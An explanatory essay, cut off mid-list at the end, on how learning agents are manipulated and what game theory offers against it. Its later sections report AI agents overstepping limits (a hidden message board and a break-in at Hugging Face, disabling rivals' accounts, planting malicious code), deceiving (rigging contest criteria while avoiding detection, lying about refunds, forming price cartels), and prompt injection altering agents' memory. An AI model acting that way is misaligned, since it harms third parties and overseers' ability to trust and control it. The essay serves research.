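# How learning agents are manipulated by other agents, and what game theory offers against it

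## Learning agents, their goals and the ways others can mislead them

A learning agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and changes its choices based on experience. Examples include a program that adjusts an online shop's prices after seeing what sold, and an assistant that is built on a large language model and keeps notes on its earlier jobs. The experience can consist of payoffs (money earned, games won), data or messages, and other parties usually control some of it. Rival shops set the prices that a pricing program reacts to, and anybody can post a review or send an email. A manipulator is a party that acts to profit from how an agent learns. Theoretical papers often call it the optimizer. The agent it manipulates is called the learner, or in some papers the victim.

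Some agents finish learning before anyone uses them. Developers train a model on collected data or simulated games, fix its parameters and release it. A manipulator can add bad examples to the training data or study the released model for weaknesses. Other agents keep learning while they are in use. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) makes this distinction for language models that help to teach themselves. At training time, these models generate their own training data. At test time, which means during use after training, they keep updating from what happens in deployment.

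Learning during use improves agents' performance enough that developers will want it. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 109 tasks from four environments, one of them a single code repository, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without memory, the model's average success rate was 28.8%. With transcripts of its own earlier attempts in its context (the text a language model reads before it answers), the rate was 49.4%, and updating the model's weights along the way raised it to 51.6%. Nobody tampered with those transcripts, but deployed agents' memories are less protected. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran agents with email and chat accounts for two weeks while twenty researchers interacted with them, some in good faith and some not. Those agents could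 rewrite their own memory and operating instructions during a conversation, so a message from a stranger could change how they behaved afterwards.

### Goals and metrics

An agent's goal is what its designers or owner want it to achieve. Its metric is the measurable quantity it optimises in place of that goal. For example, a school whose goal is to educate its pupils might use exam marks as its metric.

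When an agent optimises a metric hard enough, the metric tends to stop matching the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. David Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from four ways this happens to a single agent. If the metric is noisy, the top-scoring options owe their scores partly to luck. The agent's model may omit factors that matter only at extreme values, or optimisation may push the system into a regime where the old relationships no longer hold. The agent may also have mistaken a correlation for a cause, like someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. Manheim's cases include a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and one that deleted the file holding the target output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,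 proved that whether over-optimising is merely useless for the goal or harms it depends on the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, in particular on how often that gap is very large. Some imperfect metrics do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks every option correctly.

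### One game, played once and played often

When a second agent is present, the payoff of an action depends on what that agent does. A small game from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
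| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. The column player's best response is L if the row player chooses U, and R if the row player chooses D. The row player's best response is U whether the column player chooses L or R. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. This game has only one, U with L, in which each player gets a payoff of 1.

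Now suppose the row player can commit to a strategy beforehand, visibly and irrevocably. If she commits to D, the column player answers R and she gets 2. She can earn more by randomising. If she commits to playing D with probability 0.51 and U with probability 0.49, the column player expects 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so he still picks R, and she averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of D falls towards 0.5, her average approaches 2.5. This is her Stackelberg value, the best payoff a player can get by committing to a fixed strategy that the other player observes and best-responds to. Conitzer notes that simply announcing D would achieve nothing, because the column player knows she would then gain by switching back to U. If the other player breaks ties in her favour, the best commitment never earns her less than a Nash equilibrium would.

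A maximin strategy gives a player the highest payoff they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The row player's maximin strategy is U, which guarantees her 1. The column player's is to toss a coin between L and R, which gives him 0.5 on average whatever she does. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the maximin, Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are the same, so commitment brings no advantage. Commitment helps here because the players' interests partly overlap.

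In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can react to what happened before, and this repetition can substitute for commitment. Suppose the column player is a learner that does not know the row player's payoffs and gradually shifts towards whichever action would have earned more so far. If the row player randomly plays D 51% of the time and U 49%, the learner will come to play R. She then averages about 2.49 a round instead of 1, and the learner about 0.51 instead of 1. The learner still does well by a standard test, because its regret (how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action throughout) stays near zero. But if the column player had chosen L in every round, the row player's best response would have been U, and the column player would have earned 1 each time.

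### Manheim's five failures

In a paper circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019, Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that could do well in some circumstances to behave in ways that harm its own outcome. Either its metric has stopped tracking its goal, or the relationship it learned between actions, metric and goal has changed. The definition doesn't require malice or a breakdown of the whole system. The learner that drifted to R arguably qualifies, because L used to give it a payoff of 1 and no longer does as a result of the row player's actions.

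Two of his five modes need no attacker. Accidental steering happens when several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of his models, each agent pushes up its own variable, and the total counts as a gain for everyone up to a threshold and as a loss for everyone beyond it. If the threshold is 100, ten agents contributing 9 each produce a gain of 90. If each moves to 11, every agent's own metric rises, but the shared result falls from a gain of 90 to a loss of 110. Fishing fleets that see only their local stock can wreck a whole population this way. In a coordination failure, agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. For example, research groups may compete for a fixed pool of grants using resources they could have spent on research.

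The remaining modes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent selects circumstances in which it knows the victim's model of the system is poor. Manheim's example is Enron, the American energy company. Some electricity markets set prices by solving a known optimisation problem, and Enron could legally move those prices by choosing when to take equipment down for maintenance. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as invented reviews, or hides true evidence, for example by trading privately. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the system the victim runs on or relies on, and alters its reward function, stored data or outputs.

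### Why he thinks such failures are unavoidable

Manheim argues that any model is simpler than the system it represents, because even the game of Go has too many possible positions to list. Manheim then cites a theorem of Conant and Ashby to conclude that control through a simpler model will be imperfect. Other agents are part of the system too, and poker shows how hard they make it to model. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals before anyone bets, and each further player multiplies the figure more than a thousandfold. Bets give information about hidden cards, but players also bet to mislead, so a strong player needs a model of the others' strategies that includes their model of that player. An agent's models of other agents are therefore incomplete, and an opponent with a better model can look for errors in them.

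Learning agents often have hardly any model of the other agents around them. Manheim observes that many systems treat other agents as noise or assume that none is hostile, and today's language-model agents behave much like that. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. Stronger models do cope better with false reports. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude models chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a model could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while the larger Mythos 5 stayed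 near 0.85.

The argument is weakest in its step from "incomplete" to "exploitable". A wrong model of an opponent can hurt an agent only as far as its actions depend on that model. The column player who tosses a coin has no opponent model, and nobody can push his average payoff below 0.5. Manheim himself mentions that researchers have essentially solved two-player poker with limited bets. They did it by computing a strategy that is safe against anyone, without modelling a particular opponent. But playing safe can mean a lower payoff, since 0.5 is half of what the column player gets at the Nash equilibrium. A maximin strategy also requires a complete list of actions and payoffs, which most real systems lack according to Manheim's first premise. The column player's game, for example, does not include forging an observation or rewriting a reward function as possible moves.

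He also ends with a weaker claim than he began with, calling the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". The two claims are consistent if "unavoidable" means that some failure will occur somewhere. The premises support that, but they do not show that any given failure must occur.

### Where the categories overlap

In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim meant the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but was not sure it was either. He classed exploiting a quirk in the victim's goal function as goal co-option in that draft and as adversarial optimisation in the published paper.

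One of the journal's referees questioned the same distinctions, asking how hiding data differs from inventing it when both alter what the victim sees, whether tampering with stored training data is simply spoofing, and whether a market example of spoofing belonged under adversarial optimisation. Manheim replied in *Review Reports* that fabrication is sometimes impossible or takes too many resources where concealment is easy, or the other way round, and that tampering at the point of training can take fewer resources and be harder to notice than planting false data in the world. He admitted that the difference in the market case was small, and illustrated it with shares that trade at $5. Someone posts an order to buy a million of them at $10 and cancels it at once. An agent that buys shares to fill the order loses money because the order was cancelled, not because it misread a real order.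 Buying would have been profitable had the order stood.

A commenter on an online forum objected more broadly that several of the modes are old problems under new names. In the commenter's view, coordination failures resemble a large prisoner's dilemma, adversarial optimisation is a special case of the principal-agent problem, and spoofing, filtering and co-option are special cases of adversarial optimisation. Only accidental steering seemed new to the commenter. Manheim replied that he knew some of this work and that there were too many connections to trace in one paper.

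A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent with different interests and cannot observe what the agent knows or does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that researchers should treat teams of AI agents this way. They give the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether a worker digs hard. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes effort worthwhile for the worker and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner writes the contract. The principal-agent model therefore fits delegated work but not much other manipulation. Someone who forges reviews, for example, has no contract with the rating site, and a chess player does not work for their opponent.

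Anyone planning a defence against manipulation needs to know what the manipulator changes. The claim that spoofing, filtering and co-option are all adversarial optimisation is less helpful for this purpose, though it is fair by definition, since each exploits something the victim's model leaves out.

| What the manipulator changes | Example | Manheim's category |
|---|---|---|
| The real situation | Timing power-plant maintenance to move prices | Adversarial optimisation |
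| The evidence | Posting invented reviews | Input spoofing |
| The selection of evidence | Trading where others cannot see | Input filtering |
| The agent itself | Rewriting its reward function | Goal co-option |

A manipulator can change the real situation in two ways. It can steer a learner's behaviour by taking real actions that alter the learner's payoffs, as the row player did with her mixture. It can also exploit a blind spot by creating a situation that a trained agent handles badly, as when a chess program picks the openings its opponent plays worst. Checking whether data are genuine may expose a forged review, but it does not help against steering, where the payoffs are real, or against filtering, where every item that gets through is true. The cancelled order counts as false evidence because it offered a deal that was not available.

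With language models, it is hard to separate manipulating an agent's evidence from manipulating the agent itself. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model reads instructions and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its user. We therefore have to classify a message by its effect. It is spoofing if it changes what the model takes to be true, and goal hijacking, a plainer name for co-option, if it changes what the model pursues.

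Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, instead classify risks by the agents' incentives, as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, which is useful for studying why agents end up at odds. Google DeepMind's list of "agent traps", summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, is organised by the part of the agent under attack, such as perception or memory, which is closer to classifying by what the manipulator changes.

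### The claim about existing research

Manheim also claims that the existing literature on multi-agent AI does not address these failures. He argues that work on how agents come to cooperate or compete does not engage with safety research. Methods that limit how hard an agent optimises may stop it from exploiting others but do not protect it from being exploited. He also told the referee that even a self-driving car with a provable guarantee against collisions could be manipulated so that it never reaches its destination.

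The scope of the claim is less clear. Read narrowly, it concerns AI research, and Manheim grants in a remark that algorithmic game theory has results on building mechanisms that resist exploitation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) states the wider version, that game theory, mechanism design (the design of rules for self-interested participants) and multi-agent learning each address "only a fragment" of the security problem. Testing either version requires a standard for what counts as addressing a failure. A reasonable standard is that a result should give conditions under which the failure cannot happen or the learner's loss is limited, and actual learners should be able to meet those conditions.

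## Failures without an attacker, and what coordination research covers

Accidental steering and coordination failure both happen without an attacker, and Manheim does not always distinguish them. In one sentence, he lists overfishing as an example of accidental steering and also calls it a coordination failure. One way to distinguish them is to ask what the agents would do if they all learned how the whole system works and what the others are doing. If they would change course, the failure was accidental steering. If each would carry on because changing alone would leave it worse off, it was a coordination failure.

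### When agents cannot see the total

In Manheim's threshold model, the shared payoff equals the sum of all agents' contributions up to 100, and the negative of that sum beyond 100. If ten agents contribute 10 each and one of them moves to 11, its own metric rises by 1, but the shared payoff it is meant to increase falls by 201, from 100 to −101. The loss in this model comes entirely from agents not knowing the threshold or the other agents' contributions. Fully informed agents pursuing the shared goal would settle on a sum of exactly 100, because below 100 any of them could raise the payoff by contributing a little more, and above 100 by contributing less.

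Real fisheries differ because each fleet keeps what it catches. Suppose an extra tonne earns a fleet 1 today and reduces future catches by 3, a loss shared equally by ten fleets. The fleet that lands the tonne gains 1 and loses 0.3, so it is 0.7 ahead whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each gains 1 and loses 3, and the stock shrinks even if they all know these figures.

A sharp limit that every fleet knows helps somewhat. Suppose the stock collapses once the total catch passes 100 tonnes, and a collapse costs each fleet 50. If the other nine fleets take 10 tonnes each, the tenth has good reason to stop at 10. But if it expects them to take 12 each, the stock is lost even if it stays in port, so it may as well fish as hard as it can. Publishing the limit tells the fleets where the danger lies, but they also need grounds to trust each other. Manheim, citing the political economist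 Elinor Ostrom, similarly says that people have to notice or anticipate the conflict and have a reliable mechanism for dealing with it.

A well-known case on Amazon involved neither a threshold nor any learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. He followed the listings for several days and worked out the pricing rules. Once a day, the program of one seller, profnath, slightly undercut the other, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Bordeebook's program then set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed the margin to buy one from profnath if an order came in.

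Each rule makes sense against a seller who sets prices independently. Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. At that rate a $40 book passes $20 million after 56 rounds, and bordeebook's price peaked at about $23.7 million. This was accidental steering, since either seller would have capped its price had it known the other's rule. Manheim also mentions that readers of Eisen's blog suggested buyers could abuse such programs to get discounts. A program that copies quoted prices will follow them down as well as up, so a manipulator could deliberately exploit the flaw that these two harmless programs triggered by accident.

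### When agents compete for the same resource

In Manheim's model of a coordination failure, agents with limited funds bid for a fixed resource. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and uses its remaining money to exploit that share. Suppose two research groups have 10 each and compete for laboratory time, and a group's output is its share of the time multiplied by its remaining money. If both bid 1, each gets half the time and has 9 left, for a combined output of 9. But either group could raise its own output by bidding more. The equilibrium is for both to bid 3.33, where neither can gain by changing its bid alone. Each still gets half the time, but their combined output falls to 6.67.

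Knowing all this doesn't help a group that acts alone. If one group cuts its bid back to 1 while the other stays at 3.33, the first group's output drops from 3.33 to 2.08. The waste also grows with the number of bidders. Ten such groups would each spend 47% of their money on bidding.

Manheim says that agents overspend in this way even when they share all their goals, but the figures above are for groups that each care about their own output. If both groups cared about their combined output, and each knew this about the other, then starting from equal bids, each would want to lower its own, because bidding only moves laboratory time from one capable group to another. Agents with the same goal therefore need another reason to outbid each other, such as a metric that credits only their own work or doubt about what the others want.

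Language-model agents have produced a version of this with no money involved. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Agents in a shared codebase

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents did have a common goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a discussion forum and a shared code repository. In the groups of 80, agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but merged few. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each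 agent kept to its own files. Only the agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared code and got it merged. Appointing one agent as chief executive or prescribing which teams to form made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

Anthropic also tested conflicting instructions. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

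Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Agents that made peace had usually recognised that their peers were following different instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

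Much of the escalation therefore came from a false belief about the other agents, which better information could correct. The remaining conflict was real, because one program cannot be moved to three languages at once. The agents' goals were compatible only in that the people giving the instructions presumably wanted a working program more than a particular language.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by holding a contest over which version performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set. The contest ended the fighting but gave the agent that chose the criteria a way to manipulate the others. Manheim makes the same point about coordination mechanisms in general.

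### What coordination research offers a learner

The most direct way to get agents to cooperate is to train them together on a shared reward. This works well against accidental steering. Ten agents trained together on the threshold model would encounter the drop from 100 to −101 and learn to stay below the threshold, even if nobody told them where it was.

They learn policies suited to partners who want the same thing. Suppose nine of the fishing fleets have trained together to keep the total catch at 100 tonnes, and an outsider that always lands 28 replaces the tenth. The nine can save the stock by cutting their catches from 10 tonnes to 8, and each would rather lose 2 tonnes than the 50 that a collapse would cost. Cutting back is the right choice under the reward they trained on, but it lets the outsider take 2.8 times a fair share. Akbir, a machine-learning researcher writing on the forum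 LessWrong, describes training agents to choose altruistic policies as one approach to mixed-motive games, and notes that such policies are exploitable.

In opponent shaping, a learner accounts for how its own strategy will change what the other agents learn to do next. An ordinary learner only tries to improve its payoff against what the others are doing now. The best-known shaping method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two players' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs, an ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step the other player is about to take to increase V₂. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can influence that step through its choice of θ₁.

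The game from the first section, in which the row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R, shows what difference this makes. Let p be the probability that the row player plays D and q the probability that the column player plays R. The row player's average payoff is 1 + 2q − p. An ordinary learner in her place sees only that raising p lowers her payoff, so she moves towards U, he moves towards L, and both end up with a payoff of 1.

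His payoff, however, rises with q at a rate of 2p − 1. If he learns in steps of size η, his next step changes q by η(2p − 1), and her payoff after that step is 1 + 2q + 2η(2p − 1) − p. This increases with p when η is greater than 1/4, so if he learns that fast, she does better by playing D more often to teach him to play R. Once he always plays R, she has nothing more to teach him, so she drifts back towards U until p is close to 1/2, where he would switch. She ends up with about 2.5 and he with about 0.5, as if she had committed to her Stackelberg strategy.

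Results can be much better when both players shape each other. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to arrive at tit-for-tat, where each cooperates as long as the other does, while ordinary learners end up defecting. But a LOLA learner in effect manipulates an ordinary one. Akbir adds that shaping works only for a player who knows the opponent's parameters or way of learning, and an opponent with bad intentions has good reason to hide them. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues removed this requirement with a method that repeatedly plays against an opponent's entire learning process. It exploits ordinary learners very effectively, so it helps manipulators at least as much as it helps their targets.

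Akbir also points to a more basic difficulty, which is that a learner often cannot tell which parts of its surroundings are other agents. A child who gets wet in a playground may have been caught in the rain or hit by another child with a water pistol, who could be persuaded to stop. A learner that doesn't recognize other agents cannot try to shape their behavior.

A smaller body of work looks directly at attacks on cooperative agents. In *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021), Ted Fujimoto and Arthur Paul Pedersen argued that some techniques for teaching cooperation create weaknesses. For example, some agents coordinate by reasoning from a common set of beliefs about the game, and Fujimoto and Pedersen showed that small disturbances to those beliefs lowered the agents' performance.

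Manheim's claim about existing research is therefore roughly right for this field. Training on a shared reward can prevent accidental steering among partners who actually share it, and mutual shaping can get selfish learners out of some coordination failures. None of these methods limits what a learner can lose to a partner that profits from misleading it. Fujimoto and Pedersen address manipulation, but they demonstrate a weakness without offering a guarantee against it.

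### Deference and resistance

AI companies now train language models to work with other agents, and they have run into a dilemma that Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Training a model to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, may make it too willing to defer to other agents, while training it to resist hostile agents may lead it to exploit others and make it harder to correct.

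Anderson says OpenAI believes training models as subagents played an important role in the deference. OpenAI's published account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more limited. It describes how agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models learn to collaborate on a task. It also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents, but it does not attribute this to a particular kind of training.

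One agent in the incident hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. A third agent read the same board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical and refused to join. Deferring to other agents is more dangerous because hijacks can spread from agent to agent. OpenAI says it is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

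According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misbehaviour, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

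The evidence comes largely from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Futurism reported that in an earlier test, Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs found no such deception in Opus 4.8, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. One run lost more than $9,000 to a "membership" offer.

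Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test, though the missing training explains only part of this. It finished with $2,992 at the maximum reasoning setting, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The gap was much smaller at the next setting down, $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning at the maximum setting that it kept having to compress its memory and lost track of things. It also left its machine half empty and charged too much, and these mistakes have little to do with resisting scammers.

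The link between this training and cartels is weaker still. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 fix prices, though less often. It once raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after making an agreement with competitors. Models from other companies also try to fix prices. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a later round with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Agents also coordinated prices in Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise their profits and gave them a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on price floors. Without the channel, they used a public list to match each other's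 prices to the penny.

A profit goal and repeated contact thus seem to be enough to produce cartels. The case that Anthropic's training contributed to dishonesty is stronger, because Anthropic investigated it and the deception was gone from the next model. But Anthropic removed the business training and the training against hostile agents together, so comparing the models cannot show which of them was responsible. Deceptive behaviour also returned within weeks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models.

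Resisting manipulation does not always make an agent less cooperative. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was among the best models at ignoring a lying scout, and it also agreed to a truce in nearly all its runs in the shared codebase. It also did well on a task that requires trusting a lone dissenter. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. Only individual members knew the decisive facts, and they had to speak up and be believed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

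## Steering a learner through the payoffs it experiences

In Conitzer's game, the row player nearly halved the column player's average payoff through her own moves alone. How much a manipulator can gain this way depends on how the learner uses past payoffs to choose its next move.

### What regret measures

Regret, the learner's shortfall against its best single action, has a simple formula. If the opponent plays aₜ in round t, the learner plays bₜ, and u is the learner's payoff, then its regret over T rounds is

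Regret = max_b Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where both sums run over all T rounds and b ranges over the learner's actions. Suppose a shop changes its price daily and earns 700 in a year. If the best constant price would have earned 760 on the same days, its regret is 60.

A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, regret might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, and the learner doesn't need to know what the opponent wants.

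Having no regret protects the learner to some extent. Some single action would have earned at least the learner's maximin payoff against whatever mixture of actions the opponent used over the whole game. A no-regret learner does almost as well as that action, so in the long run nobody can push its average payoff below the maximin payoff. But a manipulator can push it down to that level. The column player's maximin payoff was 0.5, and he ended up with 0.51.

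Regret doesn't measure this kind of loss because the formula keeps the opponent's moves fixed, although the row player would have moved differently against a player who always played L. Regret is also a total over the whole game, so early gains can offset later losses.

Many popular no-regret algorithms have a further weakness, which *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls being mean-based. A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and almost never plays an action whose total is well behind the best. The standard example is multiplicative weights, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, an action 50 points ahead of another is about 148 times as likely to be picked. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and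 Zhao, 2024) also counts several other widely used methods as mean-based, including one that plays the best action so far and occasionally tries another at random.

Anyone who knows the learner's payoffs can work out these totals and predict its next move.

### A game in which the order of moves matters

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game that shows what a manipulator can do with such predictions. The manipulator picks the row, and her payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

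| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She wants the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom. If she commits to a fixed mixture that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and she gets −2. If the mixture plays Bottom half the time or less, she averages at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The most she can get by committing to a fixed mixture, her Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

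Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The manipulator plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
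| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

During the first half, Left's total rises to 50 above Right's, and Mid's falls to 500 below it. When the manipulator switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead is gone after 50 rounds. Mid is the learner's best reply to Bottom and gains 1 a round, but it takes all 500 remaining rounds to catch up with Right. Right therefore has the highest total for the last 450 rounds, and the learner plays it. The manipulator gets 0 a round for the first 550 rounds and 2 a round for the last 450, a total of 900. Ties in the learner's totals can change this by at most 4.

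The learner finishes with 0. It gained 50 from Left, lost that 50 after the switch, and then earned nothing from Right. Playing Left throughout would have earned it −450, and playing Mid or Right throughout would have earned 0, so its regret is zero. But Mid would have earned 450 in the last 450 rounds, when the learner played Right. The learner avoided Mid because of the losses it would have made earlier, against a row the manipulator had since stopped playing.

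The whole 900 comes from the order of her moves. If she had played each row just as often but alternated between Top and Bottom, the learner would soon have dropped Left. She would then have lost 2 in each Top round and won 2 in each Bottom round, for a total of about 0.

Always picking the highest total is not a true no-regret algorithm, because an opponent can repeatedly make it switch at the wrong moment. But the trick does not depend on this weakness. Against multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, the same schedule earns the manipulator about 730. She loses some 140 in the first half, while the learner is still mixing between Left and Right. Deng and colleagues proved that in longer games, with the 0.1 made suitably small, her average approaches 1 a round against any mean-based learner. She can fix her schedule in advance, without watching the learner.

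### How much a manipulator can gain

Deng and colleagues proved that a manipulator can get close to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, mean-based or not, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some other action or mixture of actions always does at least as well. The manipulator plays her Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly so that the reply she wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose such replies often.

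In Conitzer's game, if the manipulator plays D 51% of the time, R gives the learner 0.02 more per round than L. If the learner's regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, it can have played L at most about 50,000 times. The manipulator then averages at least 2.39 per round, close to her Stackelberg value of 2.5.

Whether she can get more than her Stackelberg value depends on the game and the learner. She can't in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, because the learner secures its own maximin payoff and leaves her only the rest. She also can't against a learner with low swap regret, which couldn't have earned much more by replacing each action, wherever it played it, with some other action. If the learner has only two actions, low regret about each fixed action guarantees low swap regret, so 2.5 is the most she can get in Conitzer's game. With three actions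 it doesn't, because a learner can have no regret about any fixed action and still have played Right in exactly the rounds where Mid was better.

The game with Top and Bottom shows that three actions can be enough for a manipulator to beat her Stackelberg value, but they aren't always enough. Rubinstein and Zhao studied a repeated first-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. One of the two bidders used a mean-based algorithm, and the other, the manipulator, knew it. If the item is always worth the same to the learner and the manipulator knows how much, she can't beat her Stackelberg value, no matter how many bids the learner can choose from. If the item's worth to the learner varies from round to round and only the learner sees it, she can do much better in some auctions. The private information makes the learner more exploitable here because the learner keeps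 a separate set of totals for each value the item can have.

### Selling to a bidder that learns

A seller who sets the rules of the auction can do more damage than a rival bidder. Braverman and colleagues considered one seller and one buyer who trade an item in every round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The average value is 1/2, but the seller can't see the value in any given round. With a fixed price, she can earn at most 1/4 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

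Suppose instead that she lets the buyer bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which always wins. For the first 600 rounds a winning bid costs nothing, and for the last 600 it costs 1. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm with separate totals for each value:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer bids 1 throughout.
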